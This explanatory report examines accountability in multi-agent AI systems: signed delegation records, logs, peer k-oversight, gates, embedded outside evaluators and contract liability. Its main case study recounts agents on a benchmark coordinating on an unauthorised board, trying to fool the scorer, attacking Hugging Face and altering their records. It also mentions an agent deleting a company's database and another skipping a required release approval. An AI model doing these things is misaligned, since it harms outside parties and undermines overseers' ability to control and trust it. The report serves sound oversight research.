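A signed *delegation record* shows that an agent was allowed to act, which an identifier alone does not. The party that hands over the task digitally signs the record with a secret key that only it holds, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. For example, A might sign a record that lets B's agent choose a supplier for one order of up to $1,000 before five o'clock. B then signs a further record for C, with the same limit or a lower one. Before paying, C's agent can follow the signatures back to the customer and refuse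 an order of $2,000.

Logs record what happened in between. Srinivasan proposes that regulators require every handoff to be logged, including the agent that acted, the instructions it received, its output, and the developer that built it. In the case of the wrong part, these records would show whether A's agent wrote down the wrong number or B's agent changed it.

Technical standards for tracing an agent's actions to its owner are incomplete. Srinivasan reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and made agent identity and authentication a core research priority. A NIST concept paper discusses how existing standards for managing identities could be adapted to agents. The OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls, but neither these formats nor NIST's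 work requires companies to keep such records.

Some protocols that let agents from different companies work together also deal with agent identity. Srinivasan names Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), and a group at the web standards body W3C is working on open standards for agent identity. An A2A agent publishes a card that describes its provider, its skills and the credentials it expects from callers. The card helps other agents find and contact it, but an unverified card doesn't prove who runs the agent.

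ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, takes a more public approach, with separate registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and the results of independent checks on their work. Other agents can consult these registries without relying on one company's directory. However, each entry belongs to a blockchain account, and whoever controls the account need not reveal their identity. B could build up a good record and remain anonymous to the customer it owes $1,000.

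When agents create other agents, the chain from a harm to the people responsible gets longer. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue these agents, because they are not legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang propose a graph that connects the agents to the users, deployers, developers and "fine-tuners" (companies that adapt a model by further training) whose choices shaped them. They would assess what goals each agent pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, instead of a human state of mind.

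### A framework that acts on its own traces

Most attribution methods begin after a task has failed. Alqithami's *Adaptive Accountability Framework* attributes responsibility while the agents are still running and then intervenes. It has four steps.

Each action an agent takes produces a 40-byte record with the time, the agent's number, its reward, and short digital fingerprints of what it observed and did. Servers combine the fingerprints into larger ones, so changing an old record would change every fingerprint built on it. A server signs the result every 256 time steps.

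*Detection.* A designer chooses a measure of trouble, such as how unequally the agents share a resource. The framework adds up how far that measure exceeds its normal level:

new total = max(0, old total + measurement − normal level − allowance)

It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. For example, with a normal level of 2, an allowance of 1 and a threshold of 5, a single reading of 5 adds only 2 to the total. Three such readings in a row bring it to 6 and set off the alarm.

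To attribute harm, the framework tests whether one event helps to predict a later one, and links the two if it does. An agent's responsibility depends on the chains of links from its actions to the harm, and each extra link reduces a chain's weight by 20%.

Alqithami presents the Shapley formula when defining the problem, but this scoring rule can give very different answers. In a simple chain from A to B to C to the loss, the weights are 0.512, 0.64 and 0.8, so the firms would owe about $262, $328 and $410 of the $1,000. C would owe the most because it acted last, even in the case of the wrong part, where the loss would not have happened without A's error.

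The framework first lowers the reward of the agents with the highest scores. It gives repeat offenders a "patch", a small program that blocks actions that break the rule. It can also weaken the connections between agents that seem to be colluding. After three separate alarms within five minutes, it freezes learning and brings in a person.

Alqithami tested the framework in 87,480 simulated runs of two games, one about sharing a limited resource and one about contributing to a common fund. The framework reduced rule-breaking in 96% of 324 settings, by a median of 11.9%, compared with agents that had no accountability system. When some agents were deliberately hostile, it took a median of 71 time steps to raise an alarm. When a tenth of the agents were hostile, its top suspect was correct 97% of the time, excluding cases with no attribution score.

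Removing parts of the framework shows which ones mattered. These are the results for ten agents sharing a resource:

| Version | Rule-breaking |
|---|---|
| No accountability system | 52.0% |
| Detection only | 52.0% |
| Lower rewards only | 52.0% |
| Everything except attribution | 52.0% |
| Patches only | 41.1% |
| Full framework | 41.1% |
| A fixed guard that blocks every unsafe action | 0% |

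The whole effect came from the patches, which needed attribution to reach the right agents. Lower rewards made no difference here, which contradicts Alqithami's conclusion that local penalties are enough. The fixed guard did far better than the framework and produced slightly more total benefit for the agents. If a rule is simple enough to enforce on everyone, there is little reason to trace offenders. Attribution is more useful where nobody can list the forbidden actions in advance, a case these games do not test.

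The benefit also shrank in larger groups. With 500 agents, rule-breaking fell by only 1.5%, or by 4.1% when some agents were hostile. Effects on inequality were mixed. The abstract of an earlier version, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025), reported stronger results, in which inequality fell significantly and harmful collusion or hoarding was prevented in over 90% of configurations.

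According to a theorem in the later paper, rule-breaking will stay below a ceiling if the cost of the interventions exceeds what a hostile agent can gain. With the paper's settings, the ceiling is 1.25 divided by the difference between that cost and that gain. If the difference is less than 1.25, the ceiling is above 100% and doesn't limit rule-breaking.

The simulations used an ordinary event log, without the signatures or the distributed storage, so they did not test whether the records would withstand tampering. They also assumed a supervisor that could change any agent's behaviour. A single company that runs all the agents has that power. In a chain of firms, B would have to let somebody else patch its agent, and probably would not unless a contract required it.

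### Missing handoffs, false entries and hidden owners

Observer's prescription example showed that each company's log can clear that company and still miss the handoff. Observer considers incentives a bigger obstacle than engineering, because a record of the handoff also assigns blame. If A and B must both sign the same message before the order moves on, neither can later dispute what the message contained. They will do this only if someone insists. Observer expects large customers to do so, noting that aircraft maintenance records exist because insurers and buyers demanded them.

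An agent's own account of why it acted is unreliable, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that misrepresents what drove its answer. Observer therefore recommends logging what the customer asked, what data the system retrieved, and what it sent and did.

Someone may also alter the records. Linked fingerprints make later changes visible, as long as an outsider keeps a copy of the signed result, but they don't ensure that the original entry was true. If B's agent records a check that it never ran, the fingerprint will still match the false entry. A better record would include something that only a real check could produce, such as the supplier's signed answer to a question about returns.

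Identifiers can expose confidential information. A full trail of orders would reveal A's suppliers to its competitors, and a trail of medical requests would be far more sensitive. Alqithami suggests giving agents pseudonyms and keeping the table that links them to real identities in escrow, where regulators can consult it. This protects firms from casual observers but makes whoever holds the table a target. Alqithami acknowledges that sectors with strict secrecy, such as health care and defence, would need stronger protection.

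An owner may refuse to identify its agent. The others can then refuse to deal with the agent. For example, C might pay only for orders with a valid signature. This works if most of the market does the same and the identifier leads to a verified company. If B can get a new identifier for free, it can escape its old record.

Signatures are hard to forge, but they show only whose key approved an action, not who used the key. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's data had found a genuine access token. If an agent found B's secret key in the same way, it could sign orders as B, and B would have to explain how somebody else came to use the key. Keys that expire quickly and permit only one kind of action limit the damage.

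Even if a complete and accurate trace shows that B's agent caused the loss, the customer may not be compensated, because B may have no money or its contract may exclude such claims. The $10 incentive in the three-firm example exists only if a firm that skips its check will have to pay. A trace also comes after the loss, so somebody has to watch the agents as they work to prevent it.

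## Peer monitoring and outside overseers

Another agent or a person from outside the three firms could watch B's agent while an order is in progress. The firms could also install a *gate*, software that every order must pass through and that can refuse an order.

### How many agents can stop a harm

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) bases a design standard on Jiang and Naumov's definition of responsibility, under which an agent is responsible for an outcome it could have prevented. A system has *peer k-oversight* if, for every harmful outcome, at least k agents each had a chance to prevent it, whatever the others did.

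In their example, six factories discharge waste, one after another, into three lakes. Each factory can reach two of the lakes, and each lake is within reach of four factories. The fish in a lake die only if all four choose it.

In the case called one-oversight, one AI agent makes all six decisions. It can spread the waste evenly, so it alone is responsible if any fish die. Now suppose three agents each decide for two factories: the first for 1 and 4, the second for 2 and 5, and the third for 3 and 6. After three discharges, either every lake has received one load or one lake has received two.

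If every lake has one load, the fish are safe, because only two of the remaining factories can reach any one lake. If one lake has two loads, its fish die only if both remaining factories that can reach it also choose it. Different agents control those two factories, and either agent can save the fish by choosing its other lake, so two agents are responsible if the fish die.

A single rogue agent cannot kill the fish if the others use their chance to stop it. More generally, under k-oversight a harm can happen only if at least k agents pass up a chance to prevent it, so a group of fewer than k rogue agents cannot cause it alone.

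Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions achieves k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. In the example, one agent could decide for factories 1 to 3 and another for factories 4 to 6. Each can keep every lake at three loads or fewer, whatever the other does, by putting one load into each lake. Adding more agents would not add protection unless it also changed which outcomes each agent can prevent.

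Mohsen and Naumov also give an algorithm that finds such a division or determines that none exists. Its running time grows only moderately with the size of the complete map of decisions, but the map itself grows quickly and already has 64 endings for the six factories.

In the purchasing example, no way of dividing the three checks gives two-oversight, because nobody can rule out a loss once a firm has skipped its check. A single company that ran all three checks would achieve one-oversight.

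### The cost of a second overseer

To get two-oversight, the firms would need a backup. Suppose B and C can each run a full inspection that catches every fault in an order and costs $12, the price of the three separate checks. Either firm can then prevent any loss.

If B inspects every order, C's inspection adds nothing. An uninspected order has an expected loss of $30, so C's inspection is worth paying $12 for only if B leaves more than 40% of orders uninspected. For an order that could lose $100,000, the expected loss is $3,000, and a second inspection pays for itself if B leaves 0.4% of such orders uninspected. The case for several overseers is therefore much stronger when a failure would be very expensive.

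The second overseer can also weaken the first one's incentive to inspect. Whenever k is more than one, k-oversight requires the diffusion of responsibility that Jiang and Naumov treat as a defect. Suppose B and C would each bear $500 of a loss. If C does not inspect, B expects to lose $15 and would rather pay $12 for an inspection. If C inspects, B saves money by not inspecting. The same is true of C, so each firm wants the other to inspect.

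If the two firms cannot agree on who inspects, each may end up guessing whether the other will. Neither gains by changing how often it inspects when each skips 80% of its inspections, because an inspection then saves a firm $12 on average (80% of $15), the same as it costs. Both firms skip the same order 64% of the time, and the chance of a loss is 1.92%. If C alone could inspect and bore the whole $1,000 loss, it would inspect every order and the chance of a loss would be zero.

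The firms can avoid this by giving the overseers different jobs. B could inspect every order, and C could refuse to pay until it has seen B's evidence. That is a weaker safeguard than two full inspections, but each firm knows what it has to do.

K-oversight also counts agents without accounting for whether their judgements are independent. Two copies of the same model may overlook the same fault or accept the same bad argument, in which case the system is no safer than it would be with one overseer.

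### What a second agent can see

A reviewer also needs information that the first agent lacked. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested this with 40 tasks in which three teams repeatedly changed one shared setting. The model gpt-6-sol read a log of 60 changes and had to name the current version. It was right every time when the log was complete.

Heng then hid the last entry, which left three possible answers. The model solved 12 to 17 of the 40 tasks, depending on how much it reasoned. Random guessing would solve about 13. Adding a second role to verify the answer resulted in 13 correct answers, as did a vote among five attempts, although one of the voting tasks failed for technical reasons. When Heng added one sentence stating the current version, the model again solved all 40.

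The result follows almost entirely from the design, because nothing in the log could reveal the missing entry, but it is still a useful warning about peer review. If C's agent sees only A's order and B's choice of supplier, it cannot discover that A misread the customer's request, however long it deliberates.

Reviewers can help when they have something to add. Heng reanalysed published results from TeamBench, a set of tasks for a team of three agents, in which a planner directs the work, an executor runs commands, and a verifier checks the result. Removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 percentage points, but the full team did not do significantly better than a single agent with all the information (36.0% against 31.1%). The amount of computing the agents used also differed in these comparisons, so team structure may not explain the whole difference.

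Some faults go undetected even if every agent checks its neighbour. For example, firms A, B and C may match a part in A's catalogue to one in B's, that part to one in C's, and that one back to a different part in A's. Each match looks reasonable to the two firms involved.

Heng gave agents 40 tasks with conflicts of this kind, and each agent saw only one pair of catalogues. In nine tasks, their merged results still contained a hidden conflict. Checking each pair separately found none of these conflicts, while checking the whole network found all nine. However, the agents repaired them clumsily, deleting 47 matches to resolve nine conflicts, which slightly reduced overall accuracy.

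### A limit that belongs to the team

A gate does not depend on the agents' willingness to object. Heng compared using a gate with providing better information in an experiment on a shared budget, with TeamBench's three roles and the same model throughout. In the main task, the team could run at most 20 commands. No single agent was responsible for the limit, and each could have a good reason for its next command.

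The study had 102 runs in three rounds, but only five for each arrangement in the main comparisons on the budget task. These were the results:

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Number of commands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team that can see the live count | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Gate that refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 in every run |
| Separate quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

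Seeing the count made a large difference, since the median for ordinary teams was 70, but it did not keep the team within its limit. In a later round with a live counter that could not block commands, four of five teams again went over the limit.

The zero for the gate is expected, because the gate refuses the 21st command. The teams' work did not suffer, which is more informative. On the budget task, their average progress score was 0.874 with the gate and 0.860 without it, even though the gate refused between 1 and 32 commands per run.

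Teams with quotas scored 0.960 and fully completed the task in four of five runs, compared with two of five for teams with the gate. Heng does not claim that quotas are better, because the gated teams also had to meet a stricter rule for signing off their work. One weakness of quotas is that an executor that needs a fifteenth command cannot use one of the verifier's, even if the verifier has three to spare.

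Five runs per arrangement, all with one model, are too few to estimate how often teams in general overspend. Heng also did not vary what each agent gained or lost, so the experiment does not show that the agents were free-riding. They may have judged each command on its own merits.

In the first round of 27 runs, the gate made no difference because it counted entries in an internal ledger instead of the commands the teams issued. The teams ran 22 to 67 commands against a limit of 20. A payment gate for the three firms could fail in the same way if it counted log entries instead of actual checks.

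Another of Heng's experiments tested whether gates stop actions based on outdated information. An agent in a simulated telephone company read a figure from a customer's account, and the figure changed before the agent acted on it. A gate that applied the company's usual rules let the action through in all ten episodes, while one that also rechecked what the agent had read stopped it every time. The three firms would face this problem if a supplier raised its price after B chose it but before C paid.

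The firms would not need to share the loss if a suitable gate controlled their payment. Suppose each firm earns $10 on a completed order, and the customer's bank releases the money only when it has evidence of all three checks. A firm that skips its check saves $4 but loses $10, so it checks. This works only if the bank can recognise genuine evidence, such as a supplier's signed answer. Whoever runs the gate must also do so honestly, which again raises the question of who monitors them.

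### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a very large group of agents formed a working system of peer coordination and used it to attack another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

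OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills, and meant each to work in isolation. Many tasks (30–40%, according to the benchmark's designers) were impossible because the weakness that the agent had to use could not produce the required result. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed signs of other agents.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Most of them were trying to fool the software that would score their work. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

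Agents that had already been on the board for some hours were no more restrained than newcomers. Of 533 such agents, over 90% quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully.

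The agents did not appear to free-ride. They shared discoveries that were useless for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that would probably end their own run to give the others information. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and sometimes pressed reluctant ones to keep a promise. One agent agreed to sacrifice its run even though it still had a very large budget, reasoning that "our own utility maybe already near zero".

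That remark suggests a less generous explanation. Many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. Another agent had proposed a risky experiment but withdrew when its own turn came, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit. The agents may therefore have responded to their own potential losses much as a free-rider would. Nobody varied those potential losses, so the incident cannot show whether they did.

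Whatever their motives, the agents worked hard on a harmful common project. Remedies for free-riding, such as giving contributors a larger share of the benefit or better recognition, would not have helped Hugging Face and might have made the attack more effective.

### Why the agents did not stop one another

The agents monitored one another. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Shared resources had named owners, and agents messaged others to ask them to wait or stop. After cases of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents posted keys for signing their messages.

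These controls mostly protected the project. In one case, an agent wanted to replace a missing file that another agent owned. It announced a countdown and acted only when no one objected. In another case, an agent invited vetoes on a riskier proposal but allowed only about 40 seconds for them.

Agents rarely raised ethical objections, but the objections sometimes had an effect. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another continued the attack but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a real researcher for access to data, another vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a person, and the first agent obeyed.

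No agent alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some dismissed the idea because reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A few treated the board as the authority and reported problems there.

If each of the 1,200 agents had a 1% chance of alerting someone, independently of the others, the chance that none would do so was about six in a million, so their silence was not bad luck. But the agents were far from independent. About 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They also read the same messages, so an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade many.

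In terms of k-oversight, refusing to join gave an agent little power, because hundreds of others would carry on without it. An alarm that immediately stopped the test would have let any agent on the board prevent further harm, putting k in the hundreds. But it would have protected Hugging Face only if at least one agent had used it, and the agents' reasoning gives little cause for confidence that one would have. K-oversight protects against a few rogue agents in an otherwise sound group, but not when nearly every agent goes along with the harm.

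The threat of a monitor did not deter the agents either. They had read a paper about the benchmark and believed that a scorer would search their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI used no such scorer. Many agents looked for ways to hide what they had done, and some altered their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries, and as far as the investigators could tell, all of the alterations were small tests.

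Human monitoring was slow. On 4 July, before the main test began, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage at OpenAI. Staff investigated and paused several tests, then approved a restart on 7 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week from the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models had carried out the attack. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

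Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack the next day by locking out the rest, although it had no authority over the agents and could not see their instructions. OpenAI had that authority because it ran every agent involved, but others suffered much of the damage.

### What the investigators could examine

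Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. They received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They estimated that the agents in these transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

METR has set out what independent investigators need in order to explain why agents misbehave. The Decoder's account of that list can be compared with the access in this case:

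| Access that METR recommends | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, and not the internal model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

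OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. These covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had run its own inquiry, or whether its planned remedies would work. The investigation also excluded events after 13 July, including the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The report is therefore much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI.

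OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they mark in the text. Readers have to trust them on this, which is still better than having to trust OpenAI.

The investigators could not read everything themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search and summarise them. These assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. The assistants also ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the assistants lied, but are not confident that they would have noticed if they had.

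As a matter of policy, METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. METR could not have done the work in the time available without AI assistance, so it relied on OpenAI for much of the means to investigate the company.

An overseer that wants future access also depends on the company to readmit it, which gives it a reason to be tactful even if it takes no money. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their findings.

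### Who should hire the inspector

The three firms' customer could hire her own inspector. Suppose the inspector examines the records of two orders in every hundred, at $50 per inspection, and each firm has agreed to pay $400 for a missing check. Skipping a check saves a firm $4 but adds an expected penalty of $8 (2% of $400), so all three firms check. The three checks cost $12 per order and inspections add an average of $1, for a total of $13, compared with an expected loss of $30 without any checks.

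The result may differ if the firms choose the inspector. Together they save $12 on every order if the inspector ignores missing checks, so they can offer the inspector part of that saving or hire whoever asks the fewest questions. An honest inspector earns only $1 per order before expenses, so it could not match that offer. The customer bears the loss, so she has no reason to want a lenient inspector.

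AI companies usually choose who examines them. Outside testers had usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. After the Hugging Face incident, the leading American companies began bringing in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and has been preparing to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the facts support it. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover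 every use of a model, and that an outsider cannot judge these procedures by testing the model alone.

### Access, payment and publication

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is one of the most extensive so far. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or reveal trade secrets, so it wants outsiders to examine the material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

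Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

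Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and cannot publish its review without the company's approval. Reuters reports that Anthropic plans three levels of access, and only evaluators at the lowest level need approval to publish.

The arrangements differ in who pays as well as in what the evaluator can publish:

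| Evaluator and company | Who pays | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR's general policy is to take no fee | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Accenture at Anthropic, announced September 2026 | Anthropic | More limited publication rights than METR's |

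Accenture, a consulting firm, is the hardest case for independence. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could lose much more than its evaluation fee if it displeased Anthropic, so it is in a similar position to an inspector hired by the three firms.

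Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, and Reuters found that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The companies have a legitimate concern about leaks of valuable information. However, the same information can be essential to judging a risk, and anyone who cannot see it cannot tell whether a redaction was justified. METR's right to object publicly partly addresses this problem, because it makes an excessive redaction embarrassing.

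Another objection is that there are too few overseers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would miss whatever they had no time to read. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners.

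The inspector in the purchasing example could rely on a small sample because the orders were alike and each missing check cost a firm $400. At an AI company, a single unusual training run may carry most of the risk, and a sample can easily miss it. The evaluators also cannot impose fines. The rights that Reuters describes cover access and publication, but not the power to halt a training run or remove anyone. Their main sanction is bad publicity, which works only if customers, investors or officials respond to it.

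The arrangements for outside oversight were still voluntary in late 2026. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent outside auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. A law requiring audits would make it harder for a company to avoid oversight, but if companies could still choose their auditors, lenient ones would tend to get the work.

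OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the earlier promise.

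No law forced OpenAI to keep that promise, so critics could do little more than point out the gap. Hugging Face is in a similar position over the investigation of July's attack. Wijk and colleagues could establish much of what the agents did but had no power to penalise OpenAI for it.

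## Who pays under contract and law

Even after finding out which firm skipped its check or whose agents broke into a server, an injured party can recover its money only if a contract promises compensation or a law requires it. Lawyers tend to read the contracts first, because these often settle who bears a loss before any court considers who was at fault.

Suppose the customer in the purchasing example dealt only with Firm A, whose agent found B's and C's agents during the job. B's agent runs on a language model that B rents from a large AI company. The order has failed, and the customer has lost her $1,000.

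### What the model provider owes

If B has to pay for the failure, it may try to recover the money from the company that provides its model. Under the version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* online in late November 2026, B would have little to claim. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not promise that outputs are accurate. B has to judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it, and B is responsible for all activity under its account.

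Even if B won a claim, it could not recover lost profits, lost data or the cost of buying substitute goods. It could recover other losses only up to the fees it had paid in the previous 12 months. As far as the law allows, these limits also apply to claims for negligence and strict product liability. They protect the customer as well as Anthropic.

Suppose B handles 10,000 orders a year and pays ten cents per order for the model. Its annual fees are $1,000, so it could recover at most $1,000, the cost of one failed order. If B runs no checks, about 100 more orders fail each year, at a cost of $100,000. If the provider could prevent those failures by improving the model but didn't, it would owe B at most $1,000 under the contract, although it might also fear losing B as a customer.

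The cap is defensible. The provider does not know what B buys, and it would have to charge about a hundred times as much to cover an expected loss of $10 per order. B knows the stakes and can prevent the loss for $4, but it will do so only if somebody can make it pay for a failure.

The cap does not apply to *indemnities*, which are promises to cover another party's legal bill. Anthropic's indemnity covers claims that a customer's paid use of the service, or its output, infringes intellectual property, so it does not cover a bad purchase. It also excludes claims that arise from combining the service with other companies' technology, as happens whenever agents from several firms work together.

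OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what an agent does on their behalf and require them to give it clear instructions, set limits and review its actions. Users are also responsible for the agent's purchases and must take up any errors with their bank or payment provider. If an agent works through another company's app, the user is "solely responsible" for actions taken with it, and OpenAI does not verify such apps.

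These terms make the user a monitor who bears the loss, as Alchian and Demsetz recommended, but they do not give her the access she would need to monitor the agent properly. She can limit her agent's spending and read its messages, but she cannot inspect the model behind it or the other firms' agents it deals with.

OpenAI's older *Business Terms* also capped liability at 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Reworked, a trade publication, describes 12-month caps as typical of large AI providers. Customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), the customer ultimately bears the risk of an agent's actions under many technology agreements, and "as is" terms are usual unless the parties negotiate heavily.

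The deletion of PocketOS's database shows how little such contracts can offer. PocketOS used Anthropic's model through Cursor, but even a business that contracted directly with Anthropic could not have recovered damages for lost data under the current terms.

### Contracts along the chain

Contracts ordinarily bind only the parties that made them, a rule lawyers call *privity*. The customer can therefore enforce A's promises but not a promise that B made to A. If A's terms make the customer bear the whole loss from any agent error, no firm has a reason to check for errors. If A guarantees the order instead, it has a reason to run its own check and demand evidence from the other two firms.

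When A's agent hired B's agent, A may have accepted B's terms without any person reading them. Dickinson Wright explains that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every US state has adopted, lets software make binding contracts even if nobody reviews them. B's terms may include a clause that excludes its liability.

A mistaken purchase can be binding too. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case that IMDA discusses, Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange lost access to outside market prices because the company had failed to update some security credentials. B2C2's trading program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The court held that the trades were binding. It considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, and he had not known of the mistake.

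A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have thought the price was anything but a gross error. That approach would suit AI agents better, because a programmer may never have imagined the choice an agent makes. However, businesses would find it harder to know which deals were final. If C's agent pays for unusable goods, the majority's approach would probably leave the purchase in place.

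Contracts can let a company undo its agents' transactions. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods all week while staff review the purchases only once a week. The company could insist on a right to cancel any purchase within a week. That would shift the loss to the supplier, which would presumably raise its price or refuse.

Some legal protections apply regardless of the contract's terms. UETA lets customers reverse certain mistaken transactions, and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points out that companies cannot remove this right with a disclaimer. A customer who had a chance to correct the error and did not use it has a much weaker case. Singapore also has laws that limit disclaimers, but IMDA's working group remained concerned that each party in a chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with the whole burden.

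### Whose agent was it?

If no contract helps, the customer can turn to the general law. In the law of agency, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for another, the principal, who can be responsible for what the agent does. "AI agent" does not use the word in this sense. According to Dickinson Wright, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. B therefore cannot escape liability by claiming that its software acted on its own.

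That makes it easier to hold B responsible for B's agent, but it does not make A responsible for that agent. The customer might rely on *respondeat superior*, the rule that employers answer for what their employees do in the course of their work. Srinivasan argues that this rule fails when software picks its partners, because no person authorised the particular combination.

The lack of specific authority may be less of an obstacle than that. A chose to use software that can hire other firms' agents, much as a company might let a purchasing manager choose suppliers. But B is an independent business, and companies are usually liable for their employees' carelessness but not for that of independent contractors. The more control A has over how B works, the stronger the customer's claim against A.

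A court can also treat an AI company itself as a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue the theory that Workday, which sells hiring software, could be liable for discrimination as an employer's agent. By the same reasoning, the customer might argue that B, the company, acted for A when it chose the supplier.

### When several firms were careless

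The customer could sue a firm for *negligence* regardless of who employed whom. She would have to show that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than it should have, and that this caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. A reasonable firm would probably take a $4 precaution that prevents an expected loss of $10. Real cases are less clear, and IMDA's working group could not say how many safeguards would be enough.

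A firm might reply that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. The group discussed a real case in which an agent fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step.

In general, though, a defendant only needs to have been able to foresee the type of harm, not exactly how it would happen. IMDA's example is a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its owner may not have expected theft, but should have expected that a trading agent could cause financial losses. Some members went further and argued that everyone knows agents are unpredictable, so whoever deploys one accepts that risk.

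Causation is the bigger difficulty in the case of the three firms. A claimant normally has to show that proper care by the defendant would more likely than not have prevented the loss. If A, B and C all skipped their checks, the chance that B's check would have prevented this loss is only one in three.

| Who skipped a check | Chance that B's check would have prevented the loss | Is B liable on the ordinary test? |
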